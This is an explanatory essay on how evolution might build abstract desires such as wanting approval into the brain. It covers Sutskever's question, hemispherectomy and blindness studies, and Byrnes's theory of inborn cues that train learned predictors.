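# Sutskever's question: how does evolution build high-level desires into the brain?

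## What Sutskever asked, and the answer he ruled out

Ilya Sutskever is a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the 2012 AlexNet paper, co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a podcast interview published on 25 November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that he does not know how evolution could have made people care so much about how others see them. He thinks evolution built this desire in, but being well regarded is an abstract condition that no sense organ detects.

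The two men had been discussing alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Patel wondered whether human emotions might be a case where alignment had worked, since they evolved many millions of years ago in a very different environment and still guide what people do. His example was a directive in the brainstem to mate with somebody successful. The brainstem can't recognise success in a modern city, but the cortex can, and it still ends up following the directive.

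The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, holds much of what a person learns about the world. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs basic functions such as breathing. The hypothalamus, a small structure just above the brainstem, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. Genes specify the wiring of the brainstem and hypothalamus in more detail than they specify what the cortex comes to represent, though neuroscientists argue about how much more.

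Patel was not sure whether to call his directive a value function or a reward function. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learner as good or bad, and so sets what it learns to pursue. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come, which the learner can use to judge how it is doing before the outcome arrives. Sutskever used the example of chess, where a player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without having to finish the game. Winning is the reward, and the value function's estimate falls when the piece is lost.

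Earlier in the conversation, Sutskever had connected emotions to the value function. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without any emotion. The man still spoke well and solved little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took the story as a hint that emotions adjust the human value function in some way that evolution hard-coded. His later question, though, is about innate drives, the parts of the brain's reward function that the genome specifies, such as pain being bad. If people are born caring about their social standing, then the genome must somehow specify that good standing is rewarding.

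### The puzzle

Some innate drives are easy to explain. The nose has receptors for the chemicals that give food its smell, so the genome only needs instructions for connecting the right receptors to dopamine neurons, whose firing helps the brain learn which actions to repeat. The brain can then learn to pursue food that smells good without the genome containing a concept of food.

No sensory receptor detects social standing. If a colleague has become unfriendly towards you, the evidence might be a shorter reply than usual, a glance between two other people, and your own memory of a remark you made last week. Much of the brain has to process this evidence before you have anything to be upset about. Sutskever could imagine a genome that wires up a smell sensor, but he found it much harder to imagine one that picks out the result of a complicated computation, spread over a big chunk of the brain,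 and makes people care about it. "I'm unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done," he said.

His argument rests on four premises, which he ran together in conversation:

1. The desire is inborn. Sutskever said he felt strongly that people's social intuitions are "baked in".
2. What people desire is a high-level concept. The brain has to assemble it from many pieces of information.
3. The desire evolved recently and quickly. Earlier in the interview he had suggested that most emotions come from mammalian ancestors, with a little fine-tuning in hominids, but that humans have social emotions which other mammals may lack.
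4. The desire is very reliable. Even people with unusual mental conditions and emotional problems, he said, tend to care how others see them.

The first two premises create the puzzle, and the other two make it harder. If the desire is recent, evolution had little time to build elaborate machinery for it. If nearly everyone has it, it can hardly depend on luck in each child's learning. Sutskever did not argue for any of the four at length, and a sceptic would challenge the first. Children might simply learn to want approval because it brings food, help and company, much as adults learn to want money. In that case the genome would not have to specify anything about social standing. Whether the desire is as recent and universal as he supposed is a separate question that needs evidence from infants and other animals.

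Patel put the difficulty another way. It is not surprising that people pick up desires during life, since an intelligent brain can form intelligent desires. But the genome is not intelligent, and yet it somehow specifies the feature "others think well of me", which is hard even to define.

### A fixed address in the cortex

Sutskever then offered a guess that he warned was probably false. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their near neighbours, so neurons that work on the same job, such as processing speech, need to sit close together. This is why the cortex has regions, and they lie in mostly the same places from one person to the next. He suggested that evolution might therefore have hard-coded a location. The genome would specify something like GPS coordinates in the brain, along with the instruction that the person should care about activity there.

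This idea is attractive because it reduces the hard case to the easy one. A genome could plausibly connect a patch of cortex at a known position to dopamine neurons, just as it connects the nose. The genome would not need to represent social standing, as long as social thinking always ended up in the same spot in the cortex.

The cortex does seem that dependable, at least on a coarse scale. Studies of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel, have repeatedly found the same regions active. These studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) item analysis of empathy* reports matching results in one sample of 178 people and another of 130. Questions about mental states produced more activity than factual questions in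 a network that included the temporoparietal junction (a region above and behind the ear, on both sides), the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. These regions are the obvious candidates if the genome rewards activity in a particular location.

In the interview, Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the cortex that would normally handle vision. People usually show approval with visual cues, such as a smile, but he would be surprised if blind people did not want to be liked by those around them. Sutskever agreed and gave a counterargument he considered stronger. He said that some children who have half their brain surgically removed still have all their brain regions, which "somehow move to just one hemisphere". He concluded that the location of a region is not fixed, so the theory is not true.

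Both objections rest on real findings. The research behind them is less damaging to the guess than either man supposed.

### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting an entire cerebral hemisphere, an operation called hemispherectomy. For *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain* (2019), Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues scanned six adults who had undergone it between the ages of three months and eleven years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left. The team compared them with six matched controls and with scans of 1,482 other healthy people.

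The participants lay in the scanner without a task while the team recorded which parts of the cortex rose and fell in activity together. The team then laid a standard map, based on healthy brains, over each surviving hemisphere. The map divides a hemisphere into 200 parcels belonging to seven networks. It fitted well, which would be unexpected if regions had migrated after surgery. In all six patients, activity was most closely matched between points in the same parcel, less so between different parcels of the same network, and least between different networks. Connections within networks were about as strong as in the controls. The one clear abnormality was that connections between networks were stronger than usual, and in four of the six patients they were above the 95th percentile of the large sample.

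So the surviving regions were in their usual places, as far as this map shows. Sutskever's picture of regions crowding into the remaining hemisphere does not describe them well. Most large networks in a normal brain have left and right halves that roughly mirror each other, and losing one hemisphere leaves the half in the other where it was. *Functional connectivity after hemispherectomy*, a commentary on the study, even suggests an "intrinsic plan" that unfolds whether the brain has two hemispheres or one.

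His description suits language better. In most people language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, yet many patients who lose that hemisphere recover language almost completely, so the right hemisphere must take on work it would not normally do. Uddin and co-workers (2017) examined four patients after left hemispherectomy. Connections between the main nodes of the language network had changed in all four, but the right hemisphere had kept at least part of the usual pattern.

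Resting scans cannot show what a region is for. A second study came closer to the social case. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) showed a short animated film to four adults with one hemisphere, three missing the right and one the left. Judging by their diagnoses, surgery dates and test scores, two of the four had also been in the 2019 study. In healthy viewers, the film reliably engages the theory-of-mind network and another network that responds to other people's bodily states, such as pain. The team looked for each network's regions where the standard map puts them. In each patient, activity in regions of the same network rose and fell together more than activity in regions of different networks. This pattern resembled that of four matched controls and earlier data from 33 healthy adults.

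The patients chatted with the experimenters and laughed at their jokes. They also reported problems in everyday life, including having few friends and struggling to read non-verbal signals. Each of the three without a right hemisphere had at least one unusual score on the questionnaires, and two of them scored unusually high on empathy. The team had selected people of normal intelligence who could sit through long testing, so the results show what is possible after such surgery, not what is typical. More importantly, none of the tests was designed to measure how much the patients wanted others to think well of them.

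If they did want it, as their conduct suggests, that would count against a genome that rewards a location in only one hemisphere, since people can lose either hemisphere and remain sociable. The genome could still reward a location in both hemispheres, which seems more natural anyway, given how symmetrical the brain is.

### People born blind

Patel was right that the function of a cortical area can change. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) describes more drastic changes than the one he mentioned. In people blind from early in life, "visual" circuits take part in high-level functions such as language. A genome that tied reward to a location in the visual cortex would therefore not reliably reward the same thing in everyone.

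The regions for thinking about other minds, however, seem to develop similarly without sight. Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned adults who had been blind from birth while they listened to stories. Some stories concerned people's beliefs, including beliefs formed by seeing something. Others concerned bodily sensations such as hunger, or physical representations such as photographs. Blind listeners used the same regions as sighted ones, in similar positions, and these regions responded more to beliefs than to the other topics. Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, pooled the imaging studies and concluded that early blindness does not critically affect the development of the "social brain".

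Sight makes some difference in childhood. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) compared 17 blind children and teenagers with 114 sighted ones. The same brain regions responded in the same general way in both groups, but the responses were weaker in the blind group, which also did slightly worse on questions about what characters thought and felt. In an earlier study cited there, which used tests based on touch and sound, sighted children reliably passed at about 5.1 years and blind children at about 6.7. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that 23 totally blind children aged seven to ten scored lower on false-belief tasks than 60 sighted children. Blind adults, by contrast, perform much like sighted ones.

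This mostly supports the fixed-location guess, because the social regions end up in the usual place even when a major source of social information is missing. MIT News, reporting on the 2009 study, noted that it remained open whether genes lay out these regions in advance or some other experience, such as language, shapes them. The guess is compatible with either answer, as long as the regions reliably end up in the same place.

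One could test whether the genome rewards activity in the right temporoparietal junction by studying deaf children. Richardson and colleagues report that those born to parents who do not sign, and therefore exposed to language late, are also late to develop theory of mind and the specialised response in that region. If the genome rewarded activity there, one might expect these children to start caring about their social standing later too. But the studies measured how well children reason about minds, not how much they want approval.

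### What the objections leave standing

Neither objection quite refutes the guess, but a problem that neither man raised seems more serious. The regions in question respond when a person thinks about minds, whatever the content of the thought. Someone who believes the whole office admires her and someone who believes it despises her are both thinking hard about what other people think. A genome that rewarded activity in the temporoparietal junction would reward them both equally. That would make people enjoy thinking about minds, but it wouldn't explain why they want others to think well of them.

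To build in a desire to be admired, the genome would have to specify locations much more finely than by region, down to the particular cells that represent being admired. Which cells those are presumably depends on learning, and there is little reason to expect them to be the same in two different people. Brain scans can't show whether they are, because each point in an fMRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. The similar layout of regions across people is not evidence that single concepts share a layout too. For these reasons, Sutskever was probably right to drop the idea, even if his own reason was weaker than he thought.

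All of this concerns locations in the cortex. An inborn mechanism for social desires might instead sit lower down, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Steven Byrnes, a neuroscience-minded AI researcher, has proposed a mechanism of this kind. The surgical evidence barely bears on this possibility, because every patient in these studies still had the structures where such a mechanism would sit, so their social lives can't show whether it exists. Kliemann and colleagues note that the full anatomical version of hemispherectomy often takes all the subcortical structures on one side along with the cortex, but even this leaves the patient a brainstem, and a hypothalamus on the intact side. In the more common functional version, surgeons remove part of the hemisphere and disconnect the rest, which stays in the skull. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* describes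 two children whose disconnected right hemispheres still showed coherent networks. Of the four patients in the 2021 study, one had the anatomical operation and three had the functional one.

Blindness is a harder test of such a mechanism than surgery is. The blind children Richardson and colleagues scanned had damage to the eye or optic nerve, so their hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably healthy but received almost no visual information. If Patel is right that such people want approval as much as anyone, then whatever inborn signal starts the process must be able to work from a voice, a touch, or something else a blind infant can sense, without the sight of a face.

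## How an inborn cue can train a detector for a learned concept

The problem Sutskever raised applies to more than social standing. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had already described it in general terms in 2022, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. His main example was the fear of death. A person learns the concept of death from experience, and which neurons will represent it isn't fixed in advance. Turner inferred that the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and then makes them afraid.

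Turner compared the genome's position with that of an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The trained network will probably contain something like a concept of a tree, but the engineer doesn't know where it will be, so can't write code in advance to read it. He applied the same reasoning to thinking about your family, suspecting that someone is scamming you, and believing that someone has higher status than you. Like Sutskever with smell, he made an exception for information that comes straight from the senses, and allowed that the genome could wire a crude detector for cute faces.

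Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The problem can be solved for AI systems too, and evolution solved it.
2. Evolution solved it in some way that AI developers can't copy.
3. The genome can't directly reach most of the interesting concepts and events in a human mind.

Turner argued for the third. At first he gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a circuit for detecting when a person is thinking about other people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of instinct from the 1950s. Lehrman had argued that the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which Konrad Lorenz considered innate, develops out of movements they make inside the egg. The percentages are Turner's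 hunches, and nobody has made measurements that would determine them.

Turner's argument is stronger against a genome that finds concepts by their location than against one that finds them by example. He cited blindness in rejecting the location idea, as Patel later did. One commenter on his post imagined a genome that encodes a few crude pictures of trees and, once the brain has matured, connects whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. Turner agreed that something like this was possible in theory but doubted it would work in practice. Byrnes's proposal is a detailed version of finding concepts by example.

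### Two subsystems

Byrnes calls the difficulty the symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, and Turner's post begins by linking to Byrnes's account of it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark that implies she thinks he is stupid. Some pattern of firing in his cortex represents this and has to set off an inborn reaction, but the pattern has no label that an inborn circuit could read. Saying that he learns the connection isn't enough, because learning needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and the source of that signal still has to be explained.

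Byrnes's answer depends on dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem builds the world model, the concepts and expectations that a person learns from experience. It consists chiefly of the cortex, the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the amygdala (best known for its part in fear). The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome specifies, including the innate drives. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to respond to undernourishment. It produces hunger, makes food rewarding, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

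Neuroscientists broadly agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits of this kind. Byrnes makes a much stronger claim about the cortex, that everything in the world model is learned from scratch by algorithms whose connections start out random. He admits that a reader could take the symbol grounding problem as a reason to reject that claim instead of looking for a solution.

### From a skittering shape to a word

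Byrnes uses spiders as an example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The mechanism starts in the brainstem, which receives its own visual input, separate from the visual cortex. Byrnes supposes that a simple inborn circuit there responds to small things that skitter. The circuit has no concept of a spider, so a centipede will set it off, and a venomous spider sitting still may not.

When the detector fires, the steering subsystem produces a reaction that makes the heart speed up and the person feel jittery. This reaction also serves as a training label for a circuit in the learning subsystem, called a trained predictor here and a "short-term predictor" or "thought assessor" by Byrnes. The predictor receives input from many neurons in the world model and learns to forecast the reaction by strengthening the connections that help and weakening the rest. Since the concept of a spider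 tends to be active when the reaction occurs, its connection to the predictor grows stronger.

The predictor's output runs back down to the steering subsystem and can trigger the reaction on its own. So if a friend says there is a spider on your back, you shudder, even though your brainstem has detected nothing. The genome had to specify the crude detector, the reaction, and a predictor with fixed connections to and from that reaction, but it didn't have to specify where the concept of a spider would form.

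A small calculation shows how the word comes to work alone. Suppose the predictor has two inputs, the sight of the spider and the concept of one, each with a weight that starts at zero. Its output is the sum of the weights of the active inputs. The label is 1 when the inborn reaction occurs and 0 when it doesn't. After each encounter, the weight of every active input changes by this rule:

change in weight = rate × (label − output)

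The rule is a standard one for learning from errors, and the numbers are purely illustrative. With a rate of 0.25 and both inputs active each time, three encounters go as follows:

| Encounter | Output | Label − output | Change in each weight | Each weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |

If someone now mentions a spider when none is in sight, only the concept is active, and the output is about 0.44 of the full reaction. The predictor was never trained on the concept alone, but it generalises because the concept was active during the encounters and was assigned half the credit.

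Byrnes says he is very confident about this much, but he is less sure where the predictors are. He thinks most are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens, but he hasn't tried to identify them more precisely. He thinks the training signal probably reaches them as dopamine.

### Keeping out the wrong lessons

The predictor links the reaction to whatever is active in the world model at the time, which may be the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of his eye. If the predictor's weights changed at that instant, he would learn to be startled by Taylor Swift.

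He suggests that the steering subsystem prevents this in two ways. First, it triggers involuntary attention. When the inborn detector fires, the eyes and head turn towards the spider, and the cortex has to drop the daydream and represent what the eyes are seeing. Second, it sets the predictor's learning rate to zero unless the person is attending to what they see. During memory or imagination, the predictor still produces an output, but its weights don't change.

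The same arithmetic shows why the second control matters. Suppose the person talks about spiders on five occasions when there aren't any, and each occasion counts as a label of 0. The concept's weight would lose a quarter of its value each time, falling from 0.44 to about 0.10, so people would lose their fears just by mentioning them. With the rate at zero, the weight stays at 0.44. Byrnes considers this part of his account newer and less certain than the predictors themselves, and he says he doesn't know in detail how the brain would do it.

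Someone objected to Byrnes that attention isn't selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, the person is looking straight at the bike, yet people don't come away afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so fewer things are active at once than one might think. When pressed about the bike, he accepted that the predictor does learn something about it, as well as about the basement and the lighting. Each becomes weak evidence of danger, perhaps too weak to notice when the person next sees a bike somewhere else. The effect would become noticeable if spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, and it would fade if nothing bad happened around other bikes.

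Under the rule in the calculation, a bike present only at the first encounter gains a weight of 0.25, and five harmless sightings reduce this to about 0.06. So the reply is reasonable, but it attributes to repetition much of what Byrnes had attributed to attention. The predictor will also learn to detect anything that reliably accompanies the inborn cue, whether or not that was useful to our ancestors.

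### Marblestone's case that this answers Sutskever

On 30 December 2025, Adam Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes essentially has an answer to Sutskever's question (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). Marblestone runs Convergent Research, a science organisation, and was previously a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

Marblestone had just described ideas close to those of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. He imagined LeCun listening to the podcast and complaining that he had explained them badly, a thought that would make Marblestone ashamed and want to hide. Neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the human brain evolved, so something has to connect the neurons that represent "LeCun is upset with me" to an inborn shame response. Marblestone said that, on Byrnes's account, the brain has some inborn rules of thumb for friendliness and social status,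 and predictors learn to forecast when those rules will apply. The neurons that matter for status are the ones that turn out to be useful for that forecast.

Patel saw that this might also explain how so little information can build a brain. He put the human genome at 3 gigabytes, only a fraction of which concerns the brain. (At two bits for each of about three billion letters, it is nearer 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point.) He said a reward function can be short, since one rule might take a line of code and a thousand such lines wouldn't need much space. Marblestone agreed and added that the predictors shorten the code further, because the genome only has to specify the crude cue and learning extends it to everything else. When Patel asked how much of the genome this would take, Marblestone didn't know. The argument shows that such a system could fit in the genome, but it isn't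 evidence that evolution built one.

Marblestone pointed to atlases of cell types as evidence. He reasons that a learning system can repeat the same few types of cell many times, since experience will adjust the connections between them. An inborn circuit needs particular neurons to connect to particular others without learning, and the most likely way to arrange this is to give them different surface molecules, which makes them different cell types. So if Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem should contain more cell types than the learning subsystem.

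In mice, the hypothalamus and brainstem (the midbrain, pons and medulla) have the greatest variety of cell types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. They sorted the cells into 4,998 types and found the most variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 types, and also found the most types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. They warn that their method may have missed some types in the midbrain and hindbrain, so the real difference between these regions and the rest of the brain could be larger.

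Marblestone left out Yao and colleagues' finding that the many cell types in these lower regions closely resemble one another, while the cortex and its neighbours have fewer types that differ more. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that the lower regions mainly handle survival, including feeding and reproduction, and have kept many dedicated circuits because evolution couldn't safely change them much. That fits Byrnes's division. But the brainstem also controls breathing, posture and eye movements, and a varied set of cells could serve those functions without contributing to reward. The human evidence also fits the division less well. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that, in an atlas of the adult human brain, an unusually varied class of neurons was most common in the midbrain, hindbrain and thalamus, but Byrnes puts the thalamus, a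 relay station for the cortex, on the learning side.

Marblestone's other anatomical evidence is the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives visual input and that he says has an inborn ability to detect faces and threats. Byrnes makes a weaker claim in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He writes that there is some evidence for an inborn face detector in the human superior colliculus, but that it really detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Similarly, the mouse's detector for swooping birds responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of its view. Elsewhere he says he isn't certain that the superior colliculus does all of this detection, and thinks a neighbouring structure might do some of it. Such crude detectors are compatible with his theory, which only needs them to be right often enough to train something better.

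None of this shows that trained predictors exist, but Marblestone describes some suggestive parallels in an essay for Asterisk. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body, much as one would expect if each signal trained its own predictor. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the song of an older tutor. The bird had to learn and remember that song, so in this case at least, a reward signal depends on something learned. Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" in the essay, and called it "very speculative" in the interview.

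He also notes that others had similar ideas earlier. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published a computer model of an infant that starts with an inborn sensitivity to one thing making another move. The model uses this cue to label the likely mover as a hand. Once it recognises hands, it can learn to detect the direction of a person's gaze by assuming that people look at what their hands are doing. A computer can therefore learn a social concept starting from a simple cue, at least for gaze.

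### Imprinting and proxy matching

Young birds provide a natural example. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees during a short period (13 to 16 hours after hatching, according to Byrnes) and then follows it around. In nature the object is nearly always its mother, but if she is absent, it may be another animal, a boot or a box.

Byrnes, who says he hasn't read the research deeply, sketches how a trained predictor could produce imprinting. In his sketch, a crude detector in the bird's midbrain fires at anything that roughly resembles a mother, and the predictor learns the appearance of whatever is in view. When the sensitive period ends, the predictor permanently stops learning. It then responds to that particular object, and the bird finds being near the object rewarding. The attachment to boots is what one would expect if the inborn cue is crude and the precision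 comes from learning.

Sutskever had asked a similar question while chief scientist at OpenAI. He told TIME, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that parents care deeply about their children's well-being, and wondered, "How does this imprinting work?"

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and neuroscience, treats imprinting as one case of a general method he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching". An old, inborn circuit computes a rough version of some concept, and a newer circuit learns to represent the same concept properly. Because the two tend to fire together, the brain can find the learned circuit and connect it to the old one's reactions. Cannell thinks this explains why the brain has a second visual system below the cortex. He expects the method to fail when a young animal's surroundings are abnormal, and cites chicks that imprint on humans or gliders. He also cites close relatives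 raised apart, who don't develop the usual lack of sexual attraction to each other.

Byrnes thinks the idea is very much on the right track, but he and Cannell disagree about Sutskever's own example, the desire for social status. Cannell thinks this desire isn't inborn. He thinks children discover early that what their parents believe and want has a huge effect on their lives, and they try to influence those beliefs and desires for the same reason that they learn to control their limbs. If he is right, proxy matching is real but isn't needed to explain the desire for status.

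### Setting goals through the body

In a comment on Turner's post, Jan Kulveit, a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*), disagrees with the starting point of Turner's argument. He wrote that organisms regulated their bodies, found food and avoided danger long before there was a cortex, some of them without any neurons. When the cortex evolved, the genome already had circuits that specified most of what an animal needs, and it only had to connect the new learning machinery to them.

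Kulveit believes the connection runs through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. He draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and acts to make some of those predictions come true. The genome fixes a prediction such as "not hungry", and the brain comes to care about food by learning which objects and actions keep that prediction true. Similarly, the sight of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old fear circuits that act on the body. The world model learned partly by predicting such bodily changes, so its concept of danger is tied to them from the start, and no separate step is needed to find that concept.

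Kulveit's account resembles Byrnes's despite the different vocabulary. In both, a learned concept comes to motivate behaviour by predicting the response of an older system. In Byrnes's account, dedicated predictors then feed an inborn reward function, whereas in Kulveit's the whole system works to fulfil fixed predictions about the body. Turner expected some of what Kulveit described to be true but asked how anyone knew that it gave the genome access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how it made love for one's family any easier to specify. The same doubt applies to social standing, since the body has no internal gauge for it as it does for hunger.

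Turner also objected to proxies in general. He argued that imprinting starts from something the animal can see, so it doesn't show that the genome can reach a concept with no such outward sign. He couldn't think of a proxy for being cheated that seemed plausible and would explain why people care so strongly about punishing cheats. The lack of a specific cue is also the main gap in Marblestone's answer. He refers to inborn rules of thumb for status and friendliness but doesn't say what they respond to, and the mechanism needs those cues to start.

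Cannell suggests smiles, tone of voice, laughter, touch and the direction of someone's gaze as cues. Byrnes doubts that inborn responses to facial expressions are the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He starts with cruder inborn detectors that respond to the presence of another person.

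## From noticing people to wanting their approval

Almost all animals behave differently towards members of their own species than towards anything else. They mate with them, fight them, feed their young and huddle together, so their brains must have some way of detecting their own kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the human brainstem does this with crude inborn detectors for faces, voices, a human gait, touch and eye contact. Any of these can switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of a person". A predictor learns to forecast this signal, so the signal also comes on when you think about someone who isn't there.

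### Reading someone else's feelings

The steering subsystem next needs information about how the other person feels. Byrnes's example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. Your cortex has learned concepts for feelings such as stress and pain, which normally have to fit the signals from your own body. Byrnes suggests that when the person signal comes on, attention to your own body drops for a fraction of a second. The concepts can then fit your other thoughts instead, which are about Zoe. If she seems stressed, the concept of stress becomes active.

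A trained predictor turns this into a signal an inborn circuit can use. It has learned from your own life that the concept of stress goes with actual stress. As with talk of spiders, learning is switched off when it would mislead the predictor. In this case, it is off whenever you aren't attending to your own body, so Zoe's stress doesn't weaken the link. A separate predictor, trained on what you see, learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful for you. The steering subsystem can therefore receive signals about both how Zoe seems to feel and how you react to her.

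Byrnes warns that "empathy" may overstate what happens here, since the mechanism needs only a learned association between Zoe and stress. It also works only for feelings. If you imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, no inborn circuit can use that thought, because the steering subsystem has no concept of a saxophone. He adds that gaps as brief as the drop in attention are hard to notice, so introspection can't tell us whether the drop happens.

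### From a feeling to a reward

The most important predictor for social desires is the one trained on your own pleasure and displeasure. When the person signal is on, this predictor's output indicates how pleased the other person seems. Two other quantities determine how much you value that.

One is a friend-or-enemy setting. Another person's pleasure feels good to you if you regard them as a friend and bad if you regard them as an enemy. Byrnes expects many inborn circuits to affect this setting. For instance, someone who gives you food when you're hungry might move towards "friend".

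The other is arousal, the brief jump in alertness when you notice somebody, which tracks how much the encounter matters. You might feel equally warm towards your boss and your neighbour but react more strongly to your boss's mood. As a simplification of Byrnes's circuit diagrams, with invented numbers:

reward = arousal × friendliness × their apparent pleasure

| Person | Arousal | Friendliness | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
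|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased boss | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pleased neighbour | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Displeased boss | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Displeased enemy | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.4 |

The last row is schadenfreude, pleasure at an enemy's misfortune.

Byrnes used to think that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks the strength of this desire depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

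### Why the circuit rewards approval

As described so far, the circuit makes us want our friends to be happy, which is compassion. Sutskever asked instead about the desire for other people to think well of us. Byrnes's key claim is that the same circuit produces this desire without any extra parts.

The circuit fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you, or walks up and says "hey". At those moments, the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so the feeling the circuit picks up is largely their feeling about you.

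Suppose a friend is equally happy on two occasions. The first time, you notice her chatting across the room, and your arousal is 0.1. The second time, she turns and greets you, and it is 0.6. Multiplying by a friendliness of 0.5 gives rewards of 0.05 and 0.3. If the two situations are equally common, about 86% of the reward comes while her attention is on you. You would learn to want people to be pleased with you more than you want them to be pleased in general. A voice can raise arousal just as a glance can, so the account can accommodate Patel's point about people born blind.

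A child learns from experience what makes people pleased with her, which might be telling the truth, skateboarding well or wearing the right jeans. In Byrnes's account, a concept that is active just before a reward comes to seem good in itself. "My standing at work" helps to predict many such rewards, so people come to want high standing. The genome doesn't have to encode a concept of status for any of this to happen.

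The predictors also let a thought produce a reward. In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes imagines that someone important says something confusing to you. An hour later you realise it was a compliment, and you feel the reward immediately.

The simplified formula gives the wrong answer in at least one case. If your boss looks at you and laughs at your mistake, she is pleased and is thinking about you, but you feel awful. That reaction would require the friend-or-enemy setting to flip within a moment, or some other circuit to intervene.

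### Four rewards and two kinds of status

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams, according to whether you see the other person as a friend and whether they are thinking about you:

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

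Sympathy and the desire for approval can conflict. Sympathy gives you some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink without asking. Byrnes thinks approval reward is what usually stops people from doing such things.

Approval reward accounts for only one kind of status, prestige, which people have when others admire them. Researchers distinguish it from dominance, which people have when others fear them and give way. For dominance, Byrnes suggests a parallel circuit that rewards signs of fear or submission in others, rather than signs of pleasure. He notes that it might wrongly reward you when your friend cowers before a bully who is threatening you too, so he suggests that it could switch off while you are afraid.

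### Evidence from mice and fish

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his argument proceeds. He feels pretty good about the mechanism for reading feelings, but he says the circuits for particular social drives are much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. He guesses that the friend-or-enemy setting consists of two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, but as far as he knows, nobody has identified them. The latest preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, released in May 2026, still has the subtitle "a sketch".

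Experiments show that the hypothalamus contains circuits for social needs. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its companion when they were reunited. In the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus, the team found one group of neurons active during isolation and another active during reunion. Activating the isolation neurons with light made mice that had company seek more contact. Mice also avoided a chamber where the team switched these neurons on, which suggests the activity is unpleasant.

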